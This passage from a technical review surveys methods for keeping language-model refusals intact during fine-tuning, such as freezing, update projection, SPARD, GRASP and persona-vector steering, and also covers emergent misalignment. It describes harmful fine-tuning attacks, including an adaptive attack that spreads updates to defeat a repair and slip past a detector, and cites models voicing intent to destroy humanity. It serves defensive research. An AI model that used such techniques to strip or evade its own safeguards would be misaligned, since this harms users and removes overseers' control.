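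Freezing can therefore protect a customer whose data accidentally contain a few harmful examples, but it can't stop someone who chooses how many to include. How the 5% figure applies to larger datasets is also unclear. Five percent of 100 examples is five, and the freeze also withstood five examples when all the data were harmful. If the number of harmful examples matters more than the percentage, a customer with 10,000 examples could exceed the limit with well under 1% contamination. Lee and colleagues never trained on more than 100 harmful examples, so their experiments can't determine whether the number or the percentage matters more.

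Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals despite a freeze. Wei and colleagues' freeze failed with 50 harmless examples, whereas Lee and colleagues' freeze mostly held with 95 harmless examples and five harmful ones. The studies used different models and training methods, and one froze scattered weights while the other froze a continuous block of layers starting from the bottom. Any of these differences could explain the different results.

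Knowing which layers matter for refusals can help even a provider who does not freeze them. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) uses the activations of safety-sensitive layers to find training examples that would weaken refusals, including benign-looking ones, and removes them before fine-tuning. Freezing works best when there is little harmful data, so it might combine well with this filtering. *SLDR* (2026) instead repairs the model after ordinary fine-tuning, using an adapter that acts on a few selected layers and only when needed.

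### Removing the largest directions of an update

Lee and colleagues also tested a repair that requires no knowledge of which layers matter. After fine-tuning, they split the update to each weight matrix into directions by singular value decomposition, deleted the largest ones, and kept the rest. The idea is that a short harmful fine-tune concentrates its effect in a few directions. (Safe LoRA, a better-known method, instead chooses directions by comparing an aligned model with an unaligned one.)

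This looked very effective at first. In four models, deleting the two largest directions from each matrix's update brought refusals back to between 76% and 100%, without making the models refuse many more harmless requests. Deleting two random directions never brought refusals above 26%, but this control is weaker than it appears because two random directions contain much less of the update than the two largest.

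The good results came from training only the attention matrices, and only briefly. When Lee and colleagues also trained the feed-forward matrices of Llama-3.1-8B, the refusal rate after the repair fell from 85% with one pass through the data to 71% with three and 34% with eight. None of these runs was designed to defeat the repair.

They then ran an adaptive test, in which the attacker trained the model to spread the update over all available directions. Under ordinary training, the two largest directions contained about 60% of the update's squared length. In the adaptive test they contained 15%, close to the 12.5% expected if the update were spread equally over 16 directions. Deleting those two directions left refusals at zero and 94–98% of answers unsafe. Lee and colleagues recommend five checks for any such method, the first of which is telling the attacker about the defence.

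Lee and colleagues tested a detector that a provider might use to notice when the repair is going to fail. It measures how evenly each update is spread, and they calibrated it on 75 harmless fine-tunes. It easily caught the attacks that spread their updates, but it flagged only three of the 14 cases in which the repair failed. Ten of the 11 misses were ordinary harmful fine-tunes whose updates looked no different from harmless ones.

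Deleting more directions restores refusals more reliably but could remove more of what the model learned for the customer's legitimate task. When 5% to 35% of the fine-tuning examples were harmful, deleting four directions restored refusals to 98–100%, although two or even one was often enough. With the fewest deletions that worked, the model kept 98% of its improvement in predicting the legitimate task's reference answers, but only 28% of its improvement in how closely the answers it wrote itself matched them.

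## Keeping refusals through fine-tuning by projecting updates

Freezing a layer blocks every change to it, including changes the customer's task needs, and leaves the other layers free to change. A projection can instead act on every layer and block only certain directions. Lee and colleagues chose those directions by size, deleting the largest ones from a finished update. Other researchers choose them by their connection to refusals, and some apply the restriction during training.

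### What the first-order guarantee covers

Let L_safe be a model's loss on harmful requests paired with refusals, and g_safe the gradient of that loss. After a small change Δ to the parameters, the loss is approximately

L_safe(θ + Δ) ≈ L_safe(θ) + g_safe · Δ + ½ΔᵀHΔ

where H contains the second derivatives. If Δ is at right angles to g_safe, the middle term is zero and the loss is unchanged to first order. The last term remains, but it shrinks with the square of the step, so a step half as long leaves a quarter of the error.

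This makes it important to recompute the gradient at each step. Suppose training covers a distance of 1 in 100 equal steps, and the curvature is never more than 2. If the provider recomputes the gradient each time, a step adds at most about ½ × 2 × 0.01² = 0.0001 to the loss, or 0.01 over the whole run. If the provider keeps using the gradient from the start, the increase can reach ½ × 2 × 1² = 1.

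The guarantee also gives little protection to a model that already refuses reliably. The model's safety loss is near a minimum, so g_safe is close to zero, and requiring updates to be orthogonal to it rules out almost none of the updates that would weaken refusals. Practical methods therefore restrict a larger set of directions, or wait until the safety loss has risen and then correct the increase.

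### Safe LoRA

An early method of this kind needs no safety data. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, subtract the weights of an unaligned model from those of its aligned version, usually the base and chat versions that a developer has published. For each weight matrix this gives

V = W_aligned − W_unaligned

After the customer's fine-tuning, they multiply the adapter's update ΔW by

C = VVᵀ/‖V‖

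where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. They replace ΔW with CΔW only in layers where the cosine similarity between the two falls below a threshold. The idea is an allow list made up of the directions that alignment changed.

*Safe LoRA* reports an experiment in which Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples and GPT-4 rated its answers to harmful requests from 1 (safest) to 5. With Safe LoRA, the average was 1.055. Projecting about 11% of the layers was enough for this model, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct needed up to 35%. *SafeMERGE* (2025), which introduces a later method and reimplements Safe LoRA, also reports having to search for a suitable threshold, trying values from 0.1 to 1.0.

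Two properties of the formula make the result hard to interpret. C is not a true projection, because it multiplies each direction by σ²/‖V‖, where σ is V's singular value in that direction. Over a matrix with n rows, these factors average ‖V‖/n. For the 4,096-row matrices in Llama-2-7B, the average would reach 1 only if V had a length of 4,096, which is implausibly large for an alignment update. In the layers it changes, Safe LoRA therefore probably removes most of the update in every direction. To isolate the effect of the directions, one would compare it with shrinking the same layers' updates by an equal amount. Hsu and colleagues did try the exact projection, V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, and it gave a slightly worse harmfulness score of 1.18. (If V is square and has full rank, that formula reduces to the identity and removes nothing.)

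The other problem is that a subspace contains the opposite of every direction in it. The update −V therefore lies within the allowed subspace, even though it would turn the aligned model back into the unaligned one. *CSULoRA* (2026) shrinks updates according to their overlap with the same kind of weight difference, and acknowledges that the resulting subspace is only a proxy for safety and may be entangled with other learning.

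### Protecting general ability from safety training

In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply projection in the opposite situation, where a developer is teaching refusals and wants to keep everything else. They compute gradients on small sets of general data, one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness, and use a block-list projection to remove these directions from each safety gradient g. Among all steps of a given length that leave the two reference losses unchanged to first order, the projected one lowers the safety loss fastest. This is because the part of g inside the blocked subspace has no first-order effect on how a permitted step changes the safety loss, so the steepest permitted step points directly against the remaining part.

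The method needs only 100 to 200 examples for each reference direction. Training with it took 2 hours 56 minutes, compared with 1 hour 49 minutes for ordinary fine-tuning and 4 hours 5 minutes for fine-tuning with general data mixed in.

Their headline result is an average gain over the original model across ten benchmarks. For models trained on example answers and then on preferences, the projection raised this gain from 34.0% to 42.7% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 19.7% to 33.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. But the average is over relative changes, so a benchmark with very low scores can dominate it. On SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, Qwen's accuracy was 3.3% before safety training, 0.5% after ordinary safety training and 3.0% with the projection. This 2.5-point difference accounts for 7.5 of the 8.8 points of improvement in Qwen's average. For Llama, SimpleQA accounts for more than the entire improvement.

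The instruction-following scores are better evidence. Ordinary safety training lowered Qwen's score from 64.3% to 51.9%, but with the projection it fell only to 64.0%. Llama's score fell from 67.3% to 43.3% without the projection and to 57.7% with it. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, Qwen scored lower with the projection (70.6%) than without it (72.1%).

### Correcting a step only when the safety loss is too high

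A block-list projection also removes movement that would make refusals stronger. A provider only needs the safety loss to stay below some limit τ, and Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SPARD*, build their method on that one-sided condition. Each round begins with an ordinary step on the customer's data, giving parameters θ⁺. If L_safe(θ⁺) is at most τ, the step stands. Otherwise they apply

θ ← θ⁺ − αg_safe, with α = (L_safe(θ⁺) − τ)/‖g_safe‖²

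To first order, this is the shortest correction that brings the loss down to τ. For example, if the loss is 0.5, the limit τ is 0.2 and the squared length of the gradient is 25, then α = 0.3/25 = 0.012, and the predicted reduction is 0.012 × 25 = 0.3.

In practice, the method caps α at the learning rate of 0.00005. This allows full correction of an excess of 0.3 only if the gradient's norm is above about 77. Below that, the correction is an ordinary gradient step on a safe example, taken only when needed. Without the cap, the model gave fewer harmful answers (5.0% instead of 9.5%) but solved fewer mathematics problems (81.9% instead of 85.8%).

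Chen and colleagues fine-tuned two models on school mathematics and added harmful examples equal to 10% of the training data. The table shows the share of harmful requests the models answered harmfully, averaged over four sources of harmful examples, and the models' accuracy in mathematics. SafeGrad is an earlier method that removes the part of a gradient that conflicts with safety.

| Method | Qwen-2.5-7B: harmful answers | Qwen: mathematics | Llama-3.2-3B: harmful answers | Llama: mathematics |
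|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 19.0% | 77.7% | 30.6% | 62.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 87.9% | 86.8% | 91.4% | 72.3% |
| Mix in safe examples | 73.6% | 86.3% | 82.0% | 72.2% |
| SafeGrad | 30.2% | 85.7% | 71.8% | 64.3% |
| SPARD | 9.5% | 85.8% | 12.1% | 71.2% |

Both models ended up safer than they started, which would not be expected from a method that only avoids harmful directions. SPARD trains on safe answers whenever the loss exceeds the limit, so it can repair damage built up over earlier steps. It increased training time by 8%.

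The choice of safe examples also matters. Chen and colleagues picked a set 3% the size of the fine-tuning data, favouring examples that resembled the customer's data but differed from each other. With randomly picked examples, the Qwen model gave harmful answers 15.9% of the time.

The test favoured the defence in one respect, because the safe examples and the attacks used the same four collections of harmful requests, with safe answers in the examples and harmful answers in the attacks. A provider would not usually know the attacker's topics so well. When the researchers used safe examples unlike the fine-tuning data, the model gave harmful answers 68.8% of the time, compared with 11.4% when the examples were fairly similar.

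### Whether safety has its own directions

Methods that derive a safety subspace from a weight difference assume the subspace is mostly about safety. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on five Llama and Qwen models in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*. They took the largest directions of the weight change from base to aligned model and, separately, those of the change produced by training only on safe answers. They then fine-tuned the models on mathematics, harmful answers, or a mixture, and projected the updates.

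Updates from useful and harmful training did not concentrate in the supposed safety subspace. For both, the share of the update's squared length inside the subspace grew in proportion to the number of directions, at the same rate. But the directions that alignment had changed most affected behaviour more than random ones. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, fine-tuning on a mixture with 20% harmful examples raised mathematics accuracy from 47% to 60% and the harmfulness score from 1.55 to 2.16. Keeping only the half of the directions that alignment had changed most gave 55% and 1.80, while keeping a random subspace of the same size gave 52% and 1.68. The directions that alignment changed most therefore amplify whatever the model is learning, useful or harmful.

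Removing those directions instead of keeping them did not separate accuracy from harmfulness either. Accuracy fell faster than it did with random directions, while harmfulness fell at about the same rate.

To look for a safety subspace elsewhere, Ponkshe and colleagues compared the main directions of whole updates. If the columns of A and B are two such sets of directions, their overlap is

‖AᵀB‖²/min(k_A, k_B)

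where k_A and k_B are the numbers of directions. The overlap is 0 if the sets are perpendicular and 1 if one contains the other. A shared safety subspace should make alignment and harmful training overlap most, since they push refusals in opposite directions. In fact, useful and harmful training overlapped most. In models trained only on safe answers, the greatest overlap was between that safety training and mathematics.

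Ponkshe and colleagues also compared activations on mathematics prompts and two sets of harmful prompts, with 5,000 in each. The harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with the mathematics prompts. This is weaker evidence than the weight experiments, because two groups can span the same subspace and still be easy to tell apart. If harmful prompts produce activations (x, 1) and harmless ones (x, −1), with x varying in both, each group spans the whole plane and the overlap is 1, but the second coordinate separates them perfectly. Lee and colleagues' probes did separate harmful from harmless prompts in most models.

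The weight results are limited too, because they cover only the largest directions and could miss a small direction specific to refusals. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) reports that safety training with LoRA adapters produces directions nearly perpendicular to the main directions of the model's own weights, with a similarity usually below 0.1, compared with more than 0.4 for full fine-tuning. This finding is compatible with the weight results because it compares safety training with the model's existing weights rather than with the changes a customer's fine-tuning would make.

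Entanglement most damages Safe LoRA and similar methods, which take a subspace from a weight difference and ignore signs. SPARD uses the current safety gradient, including its sign, and lost only about one point of accuracy in mathematics.

### Drift that starts from zero

Springer, Lee and colleagues argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) that orthogonality would fail even if safety had its own directions. They show how training can drift into the sensitive subspace even when the gradient of a customer's task has no component there at first.

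A model with two coordinates is enough to derive the effect. Let u be progress on the customer's task and s the position along the one direction that affects refusals. The fine-tuning loss is

−u − γus

and the safety loss is ½λs². Training follows the negative gradient of the fine-tuning loss, so u changes at the rate 1 + γs and s at the rate γu. Both start at zero, which means that s has no initial velocity. But u soon grows approximately like t, the training time, so s moves at the rate γt and reaches

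s ≈ γt²/2

Putting this into the safety loss gives

½λ(γt²/2)² = λγ²t⁴/8

Doubling the training time therefore multiplies the damage by 16. With γ = 0.2 and λ = 10, the loss is about 0.05 at t = 1 and 0.8 at t = 2. In a full model, the acceleration is the part of (∇g)g that lies in the sensitive subspace, where g is the fine-tuning gradient and ∇g contains its derivatives.

Springer and colleagues call the necessary conditions the Alignment Instability Condition:

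- a few directions account for nearly all the sensitivity of refusals
- the fine-tuning gradient initially has almost no component along them
- the acceleration into them is at least γ

They also assume smooth losses, very small steps of plain gradient descent, and a starting model that is optimal for safety, though an appendix relaxes this last assumption. The resulting damage is inevitable, as they claim, only if the third condition holds, and they did not measure γ in any model.

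### What this means for a projection applied at every step

If the provider blocks s at every step of the example, s stays at zero and the safety loss does not rise. The acceleration remains, but the projection removes the movement it would cause, provided the provider projects the step after Adam has rescaled it. Damage can come only from higher-order effects or from changes in the sensitive direction during fine-tuning.

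A curved safety loss shows the second possibility:

½λ(s − au²)²

At the start, s is still the only sensitive direction. But the values of s and u that preserve refusals now lie on the curve s = au², so holding s at zero while u grows moves the model off that curve. The table uses γ = 0.2, λ = 10 and a = 0.1.

| Safety loss | Restriction | Damage at t = 1 | Damage at t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight (a = 0) | None | 0.05 | 0.8 |
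| Straight | Block s at every step | 0 | 0 |
| Curved | None | about 0 | about 0 |
| Curved | Block s at every step | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| Curved | Block the current sensitive direction | 0 | 0 |

With very small steps, a projection that tracks the sensitive direction follows the curve exactly. A fixed projection produces the same fourth-power growth that Springer and colleagues predict, but for a different reason.

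They do not show that this happens, because their theorems describe training without projection. They direct their argument at null-space methods such as *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025), but write that drift returns unless projections are "continuously updated", so their objection does not cover a method that keeps recomputing its directions. An appendix lets the sensitive subspace rotate, but its result holds only for unprojected training in which the drift outpaces the rotation. Their argument does apply to a projection made once at the beginning, like the one in Shin and colleagues' video experiments, which left nearly all of the shortcut in place.

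The third row of the table also reveals a gap in the main proof. All three conditions hold in that row, but there is almost no damage because unrestricted training happens to bend the same way as the safe curve. The proof subtracts an error term proportional to t³ from a quantity proportional to t⁴. When t is small, the error term is larger, so the claimed lower bound requires another assumption about the curve.

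To test other parts of the theory, Springer and colleagues estimated the Fisher information from 100 safe answers. They found that a few directions dominate, though an estimate from 100 gradients can have at most 100 directions anyway. They then fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and measured each update's length weighted by this Fisher information. With full fine-tuning, the weighted length was mostly higher for the datasets that made the model more harmful, but with LoRA there was no clear relationship. They did not check the fourth-power growth or train with a projection.

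Their results confirm that fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model more harmful. Full fine-tuning on 100 school mathematics problems raised Qwen3-1.7B's harmfulness score from 1.24 to 3.42 on the five-point scale. But Llama-3.2-3B, trained on the same problems with LoRA, stayed at 1.10.

Sun and colleagues' results provide some direct evidence that directions become outdated, though for general ability and not for refusals. In preference training, the model scored 3.35% on SimpleQA when they recomputed the projection's subspace every five steps, 2.91% when they recomputed it every ten, and 1.50% when they never recomputed it. The score without projection was 1.57%, so the fixed projection gave no benefit on that test. On MMLU, however, the fixed version did best.

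### Sensitivity in the last layers

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tracked how sensitivity changes during harmless fine-tuning. The researchers first trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B models further until the models answered none of the harmful test requests. After full fine-tuning on 100 ordinary instructions, the models answered between 60% and 86% of those harmful requests.

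By their account, the model still detects harmful requests, but its last feed-forward (MLP) layers no longer turn that detection into a refusal. They decoded the intermediate layers of a fine-tuned Llama model and found that the score for words that begin a refusal still rose in layers closer to the output, but the score for words that begin a compliant answer rose more. They also measured sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher information. Fine-tuning raised the sharpness of the last feed-forward layer's output matrix by a factor of 11.2 for refusals and 1.2 for a science quiz.

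Sensitivity can therefore change greatly after only 100 examples. But the measurement doesn't show whether the sensitive direction turned or just became steeper, and only turning would undermine a fixed projection. The increase may also be partly a result of the damage. Guo and colleagues calculate sharpness from the gradient of a refusal's log-probability, which grows automatically as the refusal becomes less likely. When a single word's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.5, for example, the squared gradient with respect to its score becomes 25 times larger.

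Their causal test is also hard to interpret. Copying the final layer's activation from the original model restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing, but that activation nearly determines the next word by itself. In the October 2026 freezing experiments, restoring a middle layer at every position was enough for Llama-3.1-8B.

They also chose the 100 examples to conflict as little as possible with safety, which is more relevant to projection. One ranking, based on the similarity between each example's gradient and that of harmful training, reduced harmful answers in one Llama model from 83.0% to 54.2%. Another ranking increased them in a second Llama model from 63.4% to 70.6%. A small initial conflict therefore gives little protection once training continues. This fits the reasoning of Springer and colleagues but does not show that curvature in particular is the cause.

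The damage was easy to repair. Ten safety examples brought harmful answers back to zero after fine-tuning on 100 instructions, and 50 were enough after 5,000. In one model, starting the answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" reduced harmful answers from 59.6% to 2.1% without training. This may be why a method like SPARD needs so few safe examples. A provider might also get much of the benefit by adding a short round of safety training after fine-tuning.

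### Withholding part of the model

All these defences assume that the provider controls the training run. *Gradient Immunity* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) considers a developer who releases a model for others to train but protects a small part of it, for example by encrypting it or merging it with neighbouring computations. The attacker can choose the data, the optimizer and the training code for the exposed weights. The threat model assumes that the attacker has about 100 harmful examples and a single large GPU, and does not delete, bypass, replace or separately retrain the protected part.

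The protected part sits after the last transformer layer. It contains a fixed matrix W, built from directions that the hidden states h of known harmful examples do not use, so hW is close to zero for those examples. A first step computes

y = (hWhᵀ)h

and a second step recovers the original h by multiplying y by (yWyᵀ)^(−1/3). Every term in the first step's gradient contains hW, so harmful examples should send almost no gradient to the layers below.

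The two steps together return h unchanged, so the gradient through them is not small. The second step magnifies it by as much as the first shrinks it. In the experiments, an explicit gate blocks learning by setting the gradient to zero when ‖hW‖/‖h‖ falls below a threshold. This is gradient masking, and the null space only determines which examples are masked. Since the protected part leaves the model's output unchanged, removing it would not harm the model. The defence therefore depends on a threat model in which attackers are not allowed to remove it.

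Within that threat model, the protected models' rate of harmful answers stayed the same in all six combinations of model and dataset. On one benchmark, harmful fine-tuning raised the unprotected Llama-3.1-8B's rate from 1% to 74%, while the protected version stayed at 1%. However, Huang and colleagues set the threshold to block all of their reference examples, which included the attacker's training examples. No gradient reached the trainable layers, so the model could not have changed.

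The gate also blocks some safe training examples. On the hardest dataset, only 79% of safe examples passed it in Qwen3-14B and 69% in Llama-3.1-8B. Harmful examples from outside the reference distribution can also get through. Huang and colleagues report that the gate usually keeps working after small updates from such examples, but that large enough updates can make it fail because they change the hidden states it relies on.

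## Keeping a narrow fine-tune from changing wider behaviour

Fine-tuning can damage behaviours other than refusing harmful requests. Training on flawed examples from a single field can also change how a model answers questions unrelated to that field. This is harder to guard against because the change can take many forms, and the developer may not know which one to look for.

### Emergent misalignment

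In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 ordinary programming requests answered with insecure code. The answers did not mention the security flaws. They asked the fine-tuned models eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming. As Drake and Eberstadt recount in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time and GPT-4.1 about 50%. These answers ranged from misogyny to an intent to destroy humanity. Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment.

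Training on bad advice can affect a model's wider behaviour more than training on bad code. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model separately on several flawed datasets. The model gave misaligned answers to 4% of general questions after training on insecure code, 20% after bad medical advice, and 25–26% after bad legal or security advice. They counted an answer as misaligned if a judge model scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

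Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, describe this as shortcut learning. Every training example fits both an assistant that writes insecure code and an assistant that is the kind of character that secretly harms its user. The examples don't show which the developer meant. Emergent misalignment did not appear when Betley and colleagues presented the same insecure code as teaching material, which suggests that the implied character matters more than the code.

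### Why a change of character can be cheaper

Suppose a model's tendency to give bad advice is

b + cd

where b affects every question, and c acts only through d, the strength with which the model's activations mark a question as medical. Let d be 0.5 for medical questions and 0 for all others, and let training on bad medical advice raise the tendency from 0 to 1. Gradient descent changes b twice as fast as c, so it ends at b = 0.8 and c = 0.4. On unrelated questions the tendency is now 0.8. The narrow solution, b = 0 and c = 2, fits the training data equally well but requires a weight change more than twice as long. If the model marked medical questions more strongly, with d = 2, only 0.2 would carry over to other questions.

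Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) studied this in real models in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. They added a KL penalty that kept answers in other fields close to the original model's, and the resulting model gave bad advice mainly in the field it was trained on. The narrow solution therefore exists, but training does not normally find it. According to Kaczér and colleagues' summary, the general solution needs a smaller weight change and is more stable. Misalignment spread again after a little further training without the penalty.

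In the example, the usual training loss keeps falling as the model becomes more confident, so training still pushes the tendency upward after the penalty ends, and b again grows twice as fast as c. A penalty used in one training run therefore gives little protection in the next.

The easiest solution also depends on which parameters can change. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on insecure code and got 3.4% misaligned answers with a rank-32 LoRA adapter but 0.3% with full fine-tuning. In a single series of adapters, the rate fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64. They suggest that a small adapter has too little capacity to learn a separate rule about code, so training relies on a character the model can already represent. Restricting the size of the update may have encouraged the shortcut here.

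The pattern did not appear in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of the model. The higher-rank adapters also fitted the training data better, so rank may not be the only cause. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice produced 22% misaligned answers, nearly as many as the adapter's 25%.

### Removing a concept during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, is meant to make the broad solution unavailable. The developer first uses principal component analysis (PCA) or a sparse autoencoder to look for directions in the model's activations that represent the unwanted concept. PCA finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Features often correspond to recognizable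 concepts. The developer then interprets the candidate directions and puts the unwanted ones in the columns of a matrix U.

During fine-tuning, the model replaces its activations h at the chosen layers with

h ← (I − UUᵀ)h

This method applies a block-list projection to activations instead of weight updates. Later layers receive nothing along the blocked directions, so they cannot learn to use them. The backpropagated gradient also has no component along those directions, so it does not directly push earlier layers to strengthen them. After training, the developer switches the projection off and the model can use the concept as before.

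Drake and Eberstadt report that the PCA version reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model and about sixfold in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. The table gives Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' comparison for a 32-billion-parameter coding model. The last column shows how often the model wrote insecure code, the narrow task here, which it did 39.9% of the time before fine-tuning.

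| Method | Misaligned answers | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| Concept ablation, PCA | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| Concept ablation, sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| Gradient projection, labelled direction, one pass | 0.6% | 78.8% |
| Gradient projection, labelled direction, two passes | 3.3% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, two passes | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP, three passes | 0.0% | 92.3% |

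Similar methods can remove other misleading cues. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) reports that blocking features related to data artifacts improved the predictions of a model that reads clinical text, while blocking the same number of features related to mortality made them worse.

### Blocking the direction that training took

The last four rows of the table restrict updates and leave activations alone. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that a model may have legitimate uses for a concept, so a developer should only stop fine-tuning from increasing the model's reliance on it. Their method, GRASP, begins with an ordinary fine-tune. From each weight matrix's update it takes the largest term of the singular value decomposition, with output direction u and input direction v. It then discards that run and trains again, changing each gradient G to

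G ← G − (uᵀGv)uvᵀ

Deng and colleagues allowed only the largest directions of a clean run, whereas GRASP blocks the largest direction of a flawed one. GRASP doesn't require labels for the unwanted concept, but it works only if that concept forms one consistent direction and outweighs any single part of the task. If the task dominated the update, GRASP would block the task instead.

GRASP projects the gradient rather than AdamW's step, so the update can still move the model along the blocked direction. In the model where Gilligan-Lee and colleagues measured this movement, its size relative to the whole update was on average 49 times smaller than after ordinary fine-tuning.

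For comparison, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues instead blocked a labelled direction, calculated as the average difference between activations on misaligned and aligned answers. This prevented misalignment during the first pass through the data, but misalignment returned during the second, as the model's performance on the coding task caught up with ordinary fine-tuning. They attribute this to the character developing along new directions. A direction can therefore distinguish misaligned answers well even when training can produce them through other directions.

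They also tested GRASP on a less artificial problem, using Reddit posts about personal finance, 70% of which had right-leaning authors or content. Fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter model on these posts raised the probability of a right-leaning answer on unrelated political topics from 0.336 to 0.473. The probability rose to 0.397 with GRASP, and to 0.459 when the same directions were removed from activations during training. The quality of the model's financial answers fell from 1.69 to 0.77 on a five-point scale with ordinary fine-tuning, and to 0.99 with GRASP. The original model was better on both measures, so this fine-tune had little benefit to preserve.

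### How misalignment returns around a penalty

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, penalize unwanted features instead of removing them. They compare an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a deliberately misaligned version and list the features whose activations changed most. For each candidate, they test whether adding its direction makes the original model misaligned and whether the opposite change repairs the misaligned one. From about 131,000 features in layer 20, they select 20. For a feature that rises with misalignment, the penalty is

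λ max(0, z − z⁰)²

where z is the feature's activation in the model being trained and z⁰ its activation in the original model on the same text. Features that fall with misalignment get the reverse penalty. Changes in the harmless direction cost nothing.

They found the features using bad financial advice, then applied the penalty while training separately on six kinds of flawed data. The penalty reduced emergent misalignment by 93% on average. The share of incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the narrow tasks fell by about 4% of its original value. Penalizing 20 random features had no effect. Penalizing the 20 features that changed most, without testing whether they caused misalignment, helped only partly.

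These results come from one pass through the data. With a moderately strong penalty, a second pass brought misalignment back to about 32%, compared with 40% after one pass without the penalty. The penalty term stayed near zero, so the chosen features had not become active again.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu then investigated how misalignment had returned despite the penalty. It also returned when they froze every layer after layer 20, so it did not require changes to those layers. In the model whose misalignment had returned, they replaced the layer-20 activation of each newly generated token with the original model's. Misaligned answers disappeared, although the later layers still had their new weights. The information that caused misalignment was therefore passing through layer 20, in features the penalty did not cover. A new search found 20 such features, whose average effect on behaviour was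 about 60% of the first set's. Penalizing a combined set of 100 features kept misalignment lower during longer training but did not eliminate it.

This displacement stayed within one layer, whereas in the freezing experiments on refusals the damage moved to later layers. But if a developer blocked every useful direction in layer 20, the later layers might still learn the unwanted behaviour.

Drake and Eberstadt's measurements help explain why a short list of directions may be incomplete. They estimated a misalignment direction for each of four kinds of flawed data. After correcting for directions in which all activations vary, the most similar pair had a cosine similarity of 0.27, and the other pairs had at most 0.12. Removing a model's own direction while it answered questions reduced misalignment only from 21% to 10%.

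### Supplying the unwanted direction instead

Preventative steering, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed in *Persona Vectors* (2025), does the apparent opposite of concept ablation. A persona vector v is the average difference between a model's activations when it shows a trait and when it shows the contrary. During fine-tuning, the developer adds it to the activations at one layer:

h ← h + εv

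The developer then removes it before the model is used. Inoculation prompting follows a similar idea with an instruction in the prompt.

A one-dimensional example explains why adding and removing a direction can both work. Let a be the component along v that the model produces itself, initially 0, and suppose a total of 1 fits the training data best. The loss is

½(a + ε − 1)²

Training moves a toward 1 − ε. With ε = 1, the added vector already fits the data, so a stays at 0. If the developer instead removes the direction, the layer's output along it is zero for any value of a, so a receives no gradient and also stays at 0.

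| During training | Loss at the end | Model's own component afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0 | 1 |
| Remove the direction | 0.5 | 0 |
| Add 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Add 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Subtract 1 | 0 | 2 |

Removing the direction leaves some loss that training can still reduce by expressing the trait through other directions. Supplying the direction removes that pressure, at least in the example. Too much steering produces a model with less of the trait than it started with, and steering the wrong way makes the trait stronger.

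In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) observed the predicted reversal in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on openly malicious answers. The gradient pushed activations toward the "evil" persona vector without steering and away from it with ε = 2. The model scored 91.7 out of 100 for malicious behaviour after ordinary training, 33.3 with ε = 2 and 2.8 with ε = 9. A random vector of the same length as the one at ε = 2 left 98% of the trait in place. Steering also reduced the trait in models that already had it.

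In another experiment, they removed the gradient's component along the persona vector at every layer, without steering, and the score fell only from 90.0 to 89.6. When they instead forced that component to point away from the trait, the score fell to 0.5. Projecting out one direction therefore did not stop the model from learning the trait, presumably because it could learn the trait through other directions. Forcing the sign is not a practical alternative, because doing so for more than one pass made the model incoherent.

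Drake and Eberstadt steered models away from the misalignment direction while training them on bad medical advice. Surprisingly, misaligned answers rose from about 19% to 28% in a 32-billion-parameter model and from 24% to 50% in a 7-billion-parameter one, while steering with random directions caused no increase. They conclude that removing the direction helps when the character is a shortcut for a task such as writing insecure code, but can backfire when the training answers are openly harmful. The example also offers a simple explanation. If the steering subtracts a vector only during training, training would compensate by increasing the model's own component in that direction, as in the table's last row, whereas ablation would not have this effect.

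Preventative steering can also block learning that the developer wants. When every malicious answer in Grant and colleagues' data was also in capital letters, ordinary training taught the model to write 99.4% in capitals, but steering at ε = 2 reduced this to 50.8%. Steering lowered the score for a tendency to invent facts only from 99.3 to 86.0. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) points out that the original work did not measure the effect on refusals.

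### Comparing the defences

Kaczér and colleagues compared several defences on the same four flawed datasets, covering code, law, medicine and security. A good defence should keep broad misalignment low and still let the model learn the flawed narrow task. The table averages the four datasets, with one training run for each. "Mixed-in data" means adding ordinary instructions and answers equal to 5% of the training set.

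| Method | 7B model: broad | 7B model: narrow | 32B model: broad | 32B model: narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
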